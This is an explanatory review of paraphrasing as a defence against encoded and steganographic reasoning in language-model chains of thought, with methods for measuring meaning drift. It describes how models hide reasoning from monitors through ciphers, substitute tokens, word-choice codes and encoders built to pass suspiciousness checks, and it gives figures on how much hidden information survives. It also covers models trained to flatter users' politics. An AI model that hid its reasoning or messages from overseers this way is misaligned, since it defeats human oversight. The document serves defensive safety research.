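# Semantic drift in paraphrasers used to defend against hidden encoded reasoning

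## Encoded reasoning and why paraphrasing was proposed against it

In AI safety research, a paraphraser is a language model that rewrites another language model's text. Researchers use paraphrasers as a precaution, because rewording may destroy any hidden signal in the original text while preserving its meaning. Semantic drift is any change of meaning between a text and its paraphrase. For example, the paraphrase might omit a figure, turn a yearly sum into a monthly one, or restate a passing doubt as a firm conclusion.

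The text at issue is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Anthropic also calls it a scratchpad or extended thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that models need a chain of thought because even the best ones can't do enough computation in a single step to solve a complex problem. Instead, the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step.

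### Why monitors read chains of thought

People can read a model's chain of thought because it is in ordinary language, which Anthropic, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), called a boon for safety researchers. A monitor is a person or, often, another model that reads a chain of thought to look for unwanted behaviour. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions, and the reasoning text used to plan them, to stop that agent before it does harm. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommended investing in this kind of oversight but conceded that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' own decisions could ruin it.

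Reading a model's chain of thought is most useful when what is missing from it counts as evidence. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) sets out the argument. Some tasks need so much reasoning that a model has to write it down, so if the chain of thought contains no trace of a complicated plan, the model is probably not making one. This inference fails if the model can write its plan in a form nobody recognises.

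Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a model writes in its chain of thought in a form it can use but a reader cannot understand. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) demonstrated it on a small scale in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer political questions in whatever way would please the user. To infer the user's politics, the model first had to work out an election year from a short biography. Models that wrote out the steps could do this, but models that had to answer at once could not. They then trained models to begin with a stock opening sentence, where the choice of sentence stood for the year. These models pleased the user more often than the ones that answered directly, though a reader saw only a bland introduction. The advantage disappeared when the opening was random, so it came from the information in the choice and not from the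 extra words. Even with the code supplied, two of the six training runs failed to learn to use it accurately.

Roger and Greenblatt argue that ordinary training could push in the same direction. Developers reward correct answers and sometimes penalise the reasoning steps because they are too long or users dislike them. A model can get the reward and avoid the penalty by keeping a useful step but no longer writing it in readable form.

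### What encoded reasoning is not

Unfaithful reasoning is easy to mistake for encoded reasoning. A model may be biased towards answering "yes" and then write a plausible argument for "yes". The argument does not reflect what produced the answer, but the real cause is not encoded in the text either. Paraphrasing does not help, because there is no hidden message to remove.

Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary, as when a model slips a password it already has into a cooking recipe. Encoded reasoning requires more, because the model has to write an intermediate result in disguise, read it back, and compute the next result from it. The hidden signal is then load-bearing, meaning that the model would perform worse without it.

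Encoded reasoning need not look innocent. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained an open-weight 70-billion-parameter model to think in a simple letter-substitution cipher and answer in plain English. They then asked it 50 questions that each required identifying a person and then a US state. The enciphered reasoning named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. A monitor who comes across such a text cannot read it offhand but can see straight away that something is odd. Steganographic reasoning is the more worrying kind, in which the model computes about one subject inside text that appears to be about another. (Schulz and colleagues keep the phrase "encoded reasoning" for the illegible, undisguised kind alone. Below, that kind is "illegible reasoning".)

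Strange wording is a poor guide to whether a model's reasoning contains a hidden code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model with plainly strange wording, and they cannot tell whether it is a harmless quirk or an attempt at a code. They point out that strange text can be a leftover of training and that steganographic text can look entirely normal. Paraphrasing is attractive in large part because it does not depend on anyone finding the code first.

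### Layout, wording and meaning signals

Anwar and colleagues sort hidden signals by whether they sit in the text's layout, wording or meaning, and call these signals structural, syntactic and semantic.

A layout signal uses the formatting. A writer could choose between a numbered and a bulleted list with the same content, and a reader who knew the arrangement could learn something from the choice. A wording signal uses the choice between equivalent expressions, such as "big" and "large". A meaning signal uses what the text says. For example, a summary of a loan application might dwell on the applicant's education or leave it out. Models have discovered signals of each kind in training experiments. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the slant and coverage of a loan summary.

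The classification helps predict where paraphrasing should struggle. A paraphraser can in principle change layout and wording freely without changing the meaning of the text. If the meaning itself carries the signal, however, a perfect paraphrase would preserve the signal too.

### Rewrite the text, keep the sense

Roger and Greenblatt proposed the defence in a form that later work has largely kept. A second model rewrites the text. The rewrite must remove the hidden information, so that someone who knows the code can no longer recover it, and preserve the useful content without much loss in the quality of the answer. Their first measurements of removal were encouraging, with no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text getting through under the right conditions.

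Removing hidden reasoning conflicts with preserving the text's meaning. A paraphraser that deleted everything would remove both, while one that copied its input would keep both. Any useful paraphraser falls between these extremes, and moving towards removal causes semantic drift. How much that drift matters depends on which of three places the paraphraser is used in.

- **Between reasoning steps.** The model writes a passage, the paraphraser rewrites it, and the model continues from the rewritten version. Roger and Greenblatt's idea was that if each passage can carry only a little hidden information past the paraphraser, then enough interruptions will leave no room for an encoded line of thought. Drift in this position damages the reasoning itself, because the model goes on to build on a sentence it did not write.
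- **Before a monitor reads.** The model reasons undisturbed, and the monitor receives a rewritten copy. This can block a hidden message addressed to the monitor, which is a reasonable worry when the monitor is itself a language model. The model's answer is unaffected by drift, but the monitor may end up judging a thought that the model never had, or missing one that it did.
- **Inside a test for encoded reasoning.** Researchers train one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another copy on paraphrased reasoning, then compare their accuracy. Equal accuracy suggests that no load-bearing code was present. Anthropic has used this paraphrase-and-distil test on its own models. Here drift can imitate the very thing that the test looks for, since the second copy may do worse because the paraphraser garbled the mathematics and not because it removed a code.

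Anwar and colleagues stress that the test also has the opposite weakness. If the paraphraser leaves the code in place, both copies learn it and still reach the same accuracy.

### How real the threat is

Nobody had yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model when Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026. Researchers have, however, seen models learn parts of it under pressure.

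In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalizing chains of thought that contained certain words or symbols. On multiplication problems, a 3-billion-parameter model replaced the banned multiplication sign with a word. When they banned the word too, the model switched to another symbol, and after they had banned about 70 alternatives, it used a look-alike character that wasn't on the list. In a task that involved tracking a coin through a series of flips, with "heads" and "tails" banned, the model came to use arbitrary letters instead.

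Skaf and colleagues also tested whether the model relied on the letters. When they forced the coin-flip model to begin its reasoning with a fixed code letter, whatever the true state of the coin, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance. Forcing the same opening without a letter left accuracy at 98%. In another experiment, on stories about what characters believe, they penalised the model for using the characters' names, and it learned substitutes that it also applied to names that hadn't appeared in training.

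These experiments provide only limited evidence. The monitor was a simple word filter that a human reader would often have outperformed, and only one of the three main coin-flip runs found a working code within the six hours allowed. Schulz and colleagues object that the resulting reasoning was still legible and was not hidden in innocent text. Still, the experiments show that penalising words can change how a model writes its reasoning without changing how it solves the problem. Paraphrasing might not defeat the coin-flip code, because a paraphraser that copied every code letter would leave the scheme working.

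Schulz and colleagues tried to measure how far such results are from the real danger. They had models answer an ordinary request while using the surface form of the answer to track the running state of a hidden side task. For comparison, they tested messaging, where the prompt supplied the values to hide, and illegible reasoning, where the model did not have to maintain innocent text. They switched off the chain of thought and ran every test in the visible answer, so that poor control over the chain of thought could not explain a failure.

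Steganographic reasoning was much harder to learn than illegible reasoning or messaging. When Schulz and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, it learned illegible reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred steps. On steganographic reasoning, it was stuck at 69% encoding accuracy after 760 steps, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Training directly on worked examples did better, but where it succeeded it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging, and several models never learned the skill. When models failed, they got the first few hidden values right and did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues interpret this as a model working out a few steps internally and then writing them down, which is messaging rather than steganographic reasoning.

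Their tentative explanation is that steganographic reasoning requires the model to do too much in one step of computation. The model has to decode its last hidden value, compute the next one, encode it and write sensible text about something else.

One exception, a packing problem, fits that explanation. The model tries out several arbitrary combinations of items, and because it is free to choose which ones, its choices can easily carry hidden information. Of nine models given only instructions and examples, only GPT-5.5 reasoned steganographically on this task. It got 92% of the hidden answers right, against 46% when it had to answer without reasoning. Reinforcement learning produced the behaviour within about twenty steps. When only the final answer earned a reward, the 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance, but one about eleven times larger reached 100% by step 30. Schulz and colleagues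 note that the transcripts of real agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code. They also concede that they could apply their strongest training methods only to models below the frontier, which makes the larger model's success harder to dismiss.

Apart from the packing problem, Schulz and colleagues find their results reassuring for anyone who monitors chains of thought. They gave eight models instructions and examples for hiding a computation in answers to everyday requests, and none did better on the hidden task than it did with no reasoning.

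Evidence on the newest models is less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on demand. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. It found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their chain of thought, and that better base models and some architectural changes can let models do more without written reasoning. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's own tests, which found that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

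*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), gives figures from the AISI report. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes, while the previous best was around 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

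A model with more control over its chain of thought can more easily encode something in it, which makes a good paraphraser more valuable. But a paraphraser can't affect reasoning that a model does without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) demonstrates the extreme case, in which frontier models, without special training, do useful computation over filler tokens, meaningless text that is identical for every question and answer. Paraphrasing those tokens would neither reveal nor remove the reasoning, because the text doesn't contain it.

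## How paraphrasing removes hidden information and how much gets through

A writer can hide one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, in the choice between "big" and "large" for a reader who knows the code. A paraphraser destroys that bit when its choice between the two words doesn't depend on which one was in the input.

Censors paraphrased messages to remove hidden information long before language models existed. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The censor had kept the meaning of the message, but the recipient's question suggests that the exact word mattered more.

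### Standardising and randomising

Standardising turns every variant into one form. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter that does this to AI agents' outgoing messages by fixed rules. It maps synonyms, contractions, and active and passive constructions to one standard version, so the choice among them carries no information. Randomising picks a variant at random, regardless of the original. The reader still sees "big" in some places and "large" in others, but the pattern comes from the paraphraser's random choices.

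A paraphraser can change every relevant word without removing any hidden information. For example, if it always replaces "big" with "large" and "large" with "big", a reader who knows this can swap the words back. Information theory implies that rewriting can never add information about the hidden message, and that it removes none if the reader can still work out the original choices from the new text.

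The table shows how much of a one-bit signal survives different paraphrasing habits, if the writer uses each word equally often and the reader knows the paraphraser's habits.

| What the paraphraser does with "big" and "large" | Bits that survive |
|---|---|
| Copies the word | 1 |
| Always swaps it | 1 |
| Swaps it one time in ten | 0.53 |
| Swaps it four times in ten | 0.03 |
| Swaps it half the time, at random | 0 |
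| Always writes "large" | 0 |

A language model used as a paraphraser will usually remove some of the hidden information but not all of it, because its word choice is partly random and partly depends on the original word. Each choice leaks very little, but a writer can repeat the same message across many choices and let the reader take a majority vote. At 0.03 bits each, a hundred independent choices could carry about 3 bits. Where only two natural wordings exist, the usual instruction to avoid the original phrasing preserves the whole signal if the paraphraser always follows it, because it then swaps one wording for the other every time.

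Whether adding randomness is safe depends on the kind of data. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, looked for changes large enough to destroy a hidden message but small enough for users to accept. A little noise can achieve this in an image, but in internet protocols, which have strict rules, it can also break the legitimate message. They therefore worked out the permissible changes from the protocol's specification. Ordinary prose has no specification, so keeping the changes harmless depends on how accurately the paraphraser interprets the text.

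Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, compared a predictable rewriter with a random one. They hid short messages in the choice of synonyms in 104 answers and had a 2-billion-parameter model rewrite each answer. When the model always took the most likely next word, the decoder recovered the whole message from 1 of the 104 rewrites. When the model sampled its words at random, with three rewrites per answer, the decoder recovered it from 10 of 312. Random sampling therefore brought no clear advantage. The experiment did not cleanly compare randomising word choice with standardising it, however, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input may still give different outputs for "big" and "large".

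These survival rates may also make the rewriter look slightly better than it is. The messages were only one to four bits long, so a receiver who guessed would get at least one in sixteen right. Both rates are lower than that, presumably because the decoder often returned nothing for words it could no longer find. Dimgba and Williams caution that failing to recover a whole message does not prove that nothing leaked. They also found that a good rewriter helps little if it seldom runs. When they rewrote only the answers flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms, the predictable rewriter stopped one of the 104 synonym messages.

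Senders and receivers may also adapt to a paraphraser. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of AI agents could learn to communicate even when a paraphraser rewrote their messages from the first exchange onward.

### How Roger and Greenblatt tested the defence

Roger and Greenblatt worked mainly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Their figures are a historical starting point, but their method does not depend on those models.

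They had no natural specimens to work with, because the models of 2023 did not appear to encode their reasoning. So they planted messages themselves and measured how many came through. Each trial had four steps:

1. An encoder received a question and a random string of bits, and wrote an answer with the bits hidden in it.
2. The paraphraser rewrote the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the code tried to recover the bits from the rewritten answer.
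4. A judge scored the quality of the answer before and after the rewrite.

The quality score limits the encoder as well as the paraphraser. Training would tend to eliminate a code that made a model's answers worse, so an encoder that writes badly is not a realistic threat.

Roger and Greenblatt tried six kinds of code. Two adapted watermarking, which slightly shifts the probabilities of a model's words. Two tied the message to something in the opening of the answer, one used invented names, and in the last the model devised its own code. The encoders were programs that could call language models as often as needed, and they could agree on a code with the decoder beforehand. A model hiding its own reasoning would have neither advantage, so the tests should overestimate how much can get through. Roger and Greenblatt concede that the tests could also underestimate it, since a model trained at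 length with reinforcement learning might exploit irregularities of language that no human designer would think of.

A model that can read a hidden message can also keep it in the rewrite, so Roger and Greenblatt argue that the paraphraser must be too weak to do so. In most of their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote text that GPT-4 had helped to encode. The watermark experiments needed direct access to word probabilities, so those used the open model Llama 2. Roger and Greenblatt expected the weaker model to preserve most of the stronger one's quality, because rewording a good answer is often easier than producing one. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5% to the cost and about 50% to the waiting time.

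They assumed that a developer can train a paraphraser after fixing the weights of the model whose output it will paraphrase. They therefore left out attacks that such training would defeat, such as text written to make the paraphraser disobey its instructions. However, they did not train a paraphraser themselves and only prompted one, in two ways.

The plain prompt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only the answer, with instructions to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. The context-aware prompt also included the question, with instructions to keep only the information relevant to answering it. For example, if an answer about cooking opens with a stray number that encodes a hidden message, a paraphraser that follows the plain prompt will keep the number because it is information, but one that follows the context-aware prompt should drop it.

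The context-aware prompt makes the weaker model decide what is relevant, which is a harder decision. That may be acceptable for an answer to a user. But in a chain of thought, a remark irrelevant to the question, such as a suspicion that the task is a test, may be exactly what a monitor needs to see.

### Measuring capacity

Capacity is the number of hidden bits that a decoder can still recover from a text after paraphrasing. Roger and Greenblatt estimated it from the share of messages that the decoder got entirely right:

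C = n − f log2(1/f) − (1 − f) log2((2^n − 1)/(1 − f))

Here n is the length of the message in bits and f is the share of messages decoded perfectly. The formula assumes that a message either arrives intact or is scrambled so that every wrong message is equally likely. A random n-bit message starts with n bits of information. The two subtracted terms together measure the uncertainty that paraphrasing adds about whether the message arrived intact and, if it did not, which of the 2^n − 1 wrong messages the decoder produced.

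A six-bit message has 64 possible values. If the decoder recovers it a quarter of the time, the first subtracted term is 0.25 × log2(4), or 0.5, and the second is 0.75 × log2(63/0.75), or about 4.79. The capacity is then 6 − 0.5 − 4.79, or about 0.71 bits. That is about half of the 1.5 bits (a quarter of six) that would get through if there were a way to tell which readings were correct. The lack of one matters less for longer messages, where capacity approaches f times n. If the decoder is right only one time in 64, as it would be by guessing, the capacity is zero.

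Roger and Greenblatt point out that this method underestimates capacity, because a damaged message may still be partly readable. For example, if a decoder always recovers the first five bits of a six-bit message and guesses the last, it gets the whole message right half the time. The formula then gives about 2 bits, although 5 came through. Roger and Greenblatt also tried one estimate that treats each bit separately and another that counts how many bits were flipped, and found that their results did not depend much on the choice. The first badly underestimated the capacity of some codes, and the second could give a small capacity where there was none.

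### How much got through

The tests used 256 requests from AlpacaEval, a varied collection of instructions, and 254 multiple-choice maths problems from AQUA-RAT. Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. After paraphrasing, capacity was almost always below 2 bits per answer. Only the two codes that damaged the answers most, the invented names and the model's own codes, still carried more than 1 bit per answer.

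Llama 2's answers to the AlpacaEval requests had an average entropy of 783 bits. Entropy measures how much freedom the model had in choosing its words, and so roughly how much information it could have hidden. The remaining 2 bits are very small by comparison.

The headline figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is the same 2-bit result divided by answer length. The shortest answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions to the maths problems, averaged 748 bytes, which gives about 2.7 bits per kilobyte. GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval requests averaged 980 bytes, so the same 2 bits would be about 2 bits per kilobyte.

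Roger and Greenblatt say this figure holds only if the paraphraser is context-aware and something penalises answers that look abnormal. The penalty is needed because invented names can survive paraphrasing. In one story, a meaningless six-letter name for a town came through unchanged. A paraphraser often cannot tell whether an unfamiliar name is real, and replacing a real one would spoil the answer. Signals carried by the meaning of the text are even harder to remove, and Anwar and colleagues later found that they survive paraphrasing.

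Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo score each answer for suspiciousness and penalised those that scored high. This caught answers that blatantly used invented names. They then let the encoder check its own answers in the same way and replace any that looked suspicious with innocent ones. With this change, the encoder still got an average of 2 bits through and incurred no suspiciousness penalty, with only a small loss of answer quality.

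They explain this persistence with a simple calculation. Suppose the paraphraser and the receiver each independently detect a hidden n-bit message with probability q. The message gets through when the receiver detects it and the paraphraser does not, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q). For a 30-bit message and q = 0.9, about 2.7 bits get through on average. A good but imperfect paraphraser therefore cannot stop dense messages if its mistakes are unrelated to the receiver's.

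An average can also hide how unevenly the bits are spread across answers. A code that delivers a full 30-bit message once in 13 answers and nothing the rest of the time has a capacity of about 1.9 bits per answer under the capacity formula, which is below the reported limit. That may be harmless if the hidden reasoning needs a steady supply of intermediate results, but not if a single message could do damage.

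The amount of hidden information that gets through also depends on the length of the text. Roger and Greenblatt tested answers of around a kilobyte, while a modern chain of thought can be tens of thousands of words long. If the same rate held over 50,000 words, or roughly 300 kilobytes, about 900 hidden bits could survive. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many bits the hidden reasoning requires and how often the paraphraser interrupts it.

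### What paraphrasing did to the answers

On the maths problems, paraphrasing reduced quality very little compared with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the scores of both models' answers by 8%, even when those answers contained no hidden message. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that only some kinds of text can be paraphrased with little loss of quality. They expected the loss to be negligible for work whose value lies in legible insights, such as planning or medicine, and larger where the exact wording matters, as in poetry.

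The context-aware paraphraser knows the question, so it could have done well on maths by ignoring GPT-4's reasoning and solving the problems itself. To check, Roger and Greenblatt compared paraphrasing with several ways of discarding the original reasoning. They kept GPT-4's final answer with either no reasoning or fixed filler text. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo write its own solution and then replaced its final answer with GPT-4's, or gave it GPT-4's answer as a hint and had it write new reasoning to match.

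Paraphrasing did better than all of these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. So the paraphrases preserved something useful from GPT-4's steps. The comparison covers only the maths problems because the two models' AlpacaEval scores were too close for it to be informative.

Regenerating the reasoning puts a firm limit on how much hidden information gets through. If only the final choice among five options passes from the strong model to the new text, it can carry at most log2(5), or about 2.3 bits, whatever code the model uses. Paraphrasing has no guaranteed limit, and the average amount that gets through has been measured only for the codes people have tried. But regenerated reasoning would be useless to a monitor, who would be reading GPT-3.5-Turbo's reasoning about the problem instead of GPT-4's.

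Each of these quality scores is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred an answer to a reference answer. GPT-4 never compared a paraphrase with its original, as better measures of meaning do. On the maths problems, Roger and Greenblatt also ignored whether the final answer was correct, because a final answer is too easy to paraphrase.

One of their own sample paraphrases shows what such a score can miss. The problem is to find the probability of drawing a king and then a heart from a shuffled deck. The original answer multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphrase does the same multiplication and gets 1/208. The paraphraser corrected the arithmetic but kept the mistaken reasoning (the right answer is 1/52). A judge of quality might well prefer the paraphrase, but a monitor checking the first model's conclusion would see 1/208 instead of 1/20 and would not learn that the model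 had made an arithmetic error.

### What a weak paraphraser cannot rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt argue that paraphrasing fails because the paraphraser is weak, which is also why it can be trusted. Sometimes it understands a passage but cannot write a good alternative. A strong model might hide a message in its choice of example when illustrating an abstract idea. To remove that message, the paraphraser would have to find a different example and rebuild the explanation around it, which it may be unable to do. Their extreme case is a large prime number in a cryptographic program. The paraphraser may recognise that the number could be hiding something but be unable to generate another large prime.

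In other cases the paraphraser is not capable enough to identify which parts of the text it can safely change. For example, the order of two function calls in a program can carry a bit of hidden information. Swapping the calls at random destroys that bit, which is harmless if the order doesn't matter but breaks the program if the second call depends on the first. Telling these cases apart can require a deep understanding of the whole codebase, so a weak paraphraser has to either leave the possible signal in place or risk changing what the code does.

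The proposed remedy is to constrain the writer. An evaluator could penalise text that is hard to paraphrase, for instance when a model uses an obscure example of a phenomenon instead of the standard one, or uses primes that don't come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could reduce the number of optional choices, such as the order of independent calls. This again standardises the text, but before it reaches the paraphraser, and it works only where a standard choice exists and is good enough for the task.

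Roger and Greenblatt did not test code or scientific papers, which they expected to be harder than their two datasets. Their experiments paired models one generation apart, and they warned that the difficulty could grow over time. If the best model in use becomes much more capable than the best model that cannot write or read hidden codes, paraphrasing by the weaker model may degrade the stronger model's work too much to be practical.

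## How to measure whether a rewrite kept its meaning

Detecting drift requires comparing a paraphrase with its original and deciding what counts as a difference, so quality scores like Roger and Greenblatt's cannot reveal it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. For example, changing "the effect may persist" to "the effect will persist" rules out the possibility that the effect disappears. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether the effect persisted. It should also be done in reverse, because a rewrite that drops a detail allows situations that the original ruled out.

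### Kinds of drift

A hypothetical chain of thought contains the step "The pump probably moves 40 litres per minute, so the tank will not be full by noon." A paraphraser could change its meaning in several ways.

| Kind of drift | Example |
|---|---|
| Figure | "400 litres per minute" |
| Unit | "40 litres per hour" |
| Certainty | "The pump moves 40 litres per minute" |
| Negation | "the tank will be full by noon" |
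| Omission | The clause about the pump disappears |
| Addition | "The pump, which is old, probably moves…" |
| Substituted term | "the boiler will not be full by noon" |

The kinds overlap. Dropping "probably" is also an omission, but it has its own row because it presents a guess as a fact. A paraphraser can broaden a claim by substituting a term ("some streams" becomes "all streams") or by omitting the words that limited it.

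A good measure should reject a copy of the pump sentence with "minute" changed to "hour". It should accept this faithful rewording: "At noon the tank will still have room, because the likely flow from the pump is 40 litres each minute." The table compares the main measures on these two rewrites.

| Measure | Copy with the wrong unit | Faithful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Share of new word pairs | 13% | 79% |
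| Embedding similarity | Probably higher | Probably lower |
| Two-way entailment, if judged correctly | Fails | Holds |
| A careful judge | Rejects | Accepts |
| "Will the tank be full by noon?" | No | No |
| "How much does the pump move in half an hour?" | About 20 litres | About 1,200 litres |

### Word overlap

ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words two texts share. The usual score is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the total number of pairs in both texts. The pump sentence has 16 pairs, and changing "minute" to "hour" changes two of them, which gives 28/32, or 0.88. The faithful rewording has 19 pairs but shares only four with the original, which gives 8/35, or 0.23. The share of new word pairs is the proportion of the rewrite's pairs that aren't in the original, which is 15 of 19 for the faithful rewording.

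Both measures therefore rank the wrong sentence higher. They do show how much a paraphraser changed the wording, and Anwar and colleagues use them for that, but use a judge model and a decision task to assess meaning. A low ROUGE-2 score may even be desirable in a defence that works by changing the wording.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. A checker can accept every rewrite whose similarity to the original is above a fixed threshold.

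Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested such a checker from a working AI agent system, where it was used to detect rewrites that no longer gave the same instruction. All 56 rewrites with a deliberately broken meaning passed, with similarities of at least 0.83 against a threshold of 0.60. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Moving the threshold would not have helped much, since even one tuned on the test data gave a balanced accuracy of at most 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

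Changed quantities and units were among the worst cases. A rewrite with the wrong quantity or unit scored as more similar to the original than the faithful rewrite did 84% of the time in one of Frias's two sets of texts and 93% in the other. This happens because a writer can often reverse a text's meaning by changing one word, while restating it replaces most of the words. In Frias's material, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%.

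Small changes can be even harder to detect in long sentences. In a 44-word example about grant funding from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96, while adding a negation gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

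Embeddings are also poor at distinguishing numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number. The models matched the question to the right answer 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, found that BERTScore, a popular embedding-based measure, often gave high similarity scores to financial statements with critically different numbers.

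Embeddings carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared texts with equal word overlap, the two strongest of nine embedding setups distinguished reversals from paraphrases 79% to 90% of the time. But the best threshold depended on how much the wording had changed, and a correction for this that worked on one set of texts performed close to chance on another. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per condition in the main one.

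*Computation Over Geometry* (2026) suggests a more basic limit of comparing embeddings made separately for each sentence. On sentence pairs matched for word overlap, these embeddings captured whether the sentences meant the same thing less well than a model that read both together.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes the standard task, in which a model labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If each text entails the other, they have the same meaning.

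Checking entailment in both directions helps to identify the kind of drift. If the rewrite omits something, the original entails the rewrite, but the rewrite doesn't entail the original. If the rewrite adds something or drops a hedge, it entails the original, but the original doesn't entail it. For example, if a rewrite changes "the pump probably moves 40 litres" to "the pump moves 40 litres", the original no longer supports the rewrite's stronger claim. A wrong unit or a lost negation usually makes the rewrite contradict the original.

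Models built for this task have often failed to apply the definition correctly. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) examined 100 errors by a leading model of the time and attributed 29 to word overlap. The model labeled sentence pairs that shared many words as entailment even when they were unrelated, and labeled entailed pairs that shared few words as neutral. A paraphrase checker that made these errors would approve the wrong pump sentence and reject the faithful one. In *EQUATE* (2019), which tested reasoning about quantities, several models did worse on average than always guessing the most common label. *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (2022) found that two later models also lost accuracy on words like "some" and "most".

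Frias tried an entailment model in place of the embedding checker. It distinguished broken rewrites from faithful ones 83% of the time on the first set of texts but 53% on the second. Although the second result has a wide margin of error, it gives little reason to trust an entailment model on unfamiliar text without testing it on such text first.

### A model as judge

A judge model takes both texts as input and outputs whether they mean the same thing, which avoids comparing separate embeddings. Its answer may still be less accurate than its internal processing would allow. *Computation Over Geometry* reports that Llama 3 and Mistral scored 0.90 when researchers read the answer from inside the model and 0.61 when they used the model's output.

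Kaliutau tested whether rewording distracts a judge from a change of meaning. In each of 80 short passages, Kaliutau made one change of certainty, frequency or precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". One version left the rest of the passage the same, while in the other a model reworded everything except the altered sentence. The judges should have rejected both versions.

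The judges approved passages with altered meaning far more often when the surrounding text was also reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the surrounding text was unchanged and 60 of 77 when it was reworded. GLM 5.3 Flash, the strictest of the four judges on the reworded passages, went from 0 of 74 to 18 of 78. This is a problem for checking paraphrasers, because they reword the whole text. In one case, DeepSeek approved a passage while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", so it had detected the change but treated it as acceptable.

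A short checklist largely fixed this. Judges had to check every qualification, negation, frequency and causal claim, and reject any change of certainty. Three of the judges then wrongly approved at most one passage each, but Gemma 4 31B still wrongly approved 19 of 80. The faithful versions in the test differed from the originals only in a heading, so it is unclear how many good paraphrases the checklist would reject.

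Omissions are harder for judges to catch than additions or alterations, because a missing fact leaves no text to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of clinical notes that differed in one fact and gave judges the consultation transcript to check them against. Counting ties as half, eight judge designs ranked a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, but a note with a missing fact only 50% to 63% of the time. The judges answered without reasoning first, so these results may understate how well a judge that reasons could do.

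Rewording the instructions and asking several times did not make the judges usable for detecting omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

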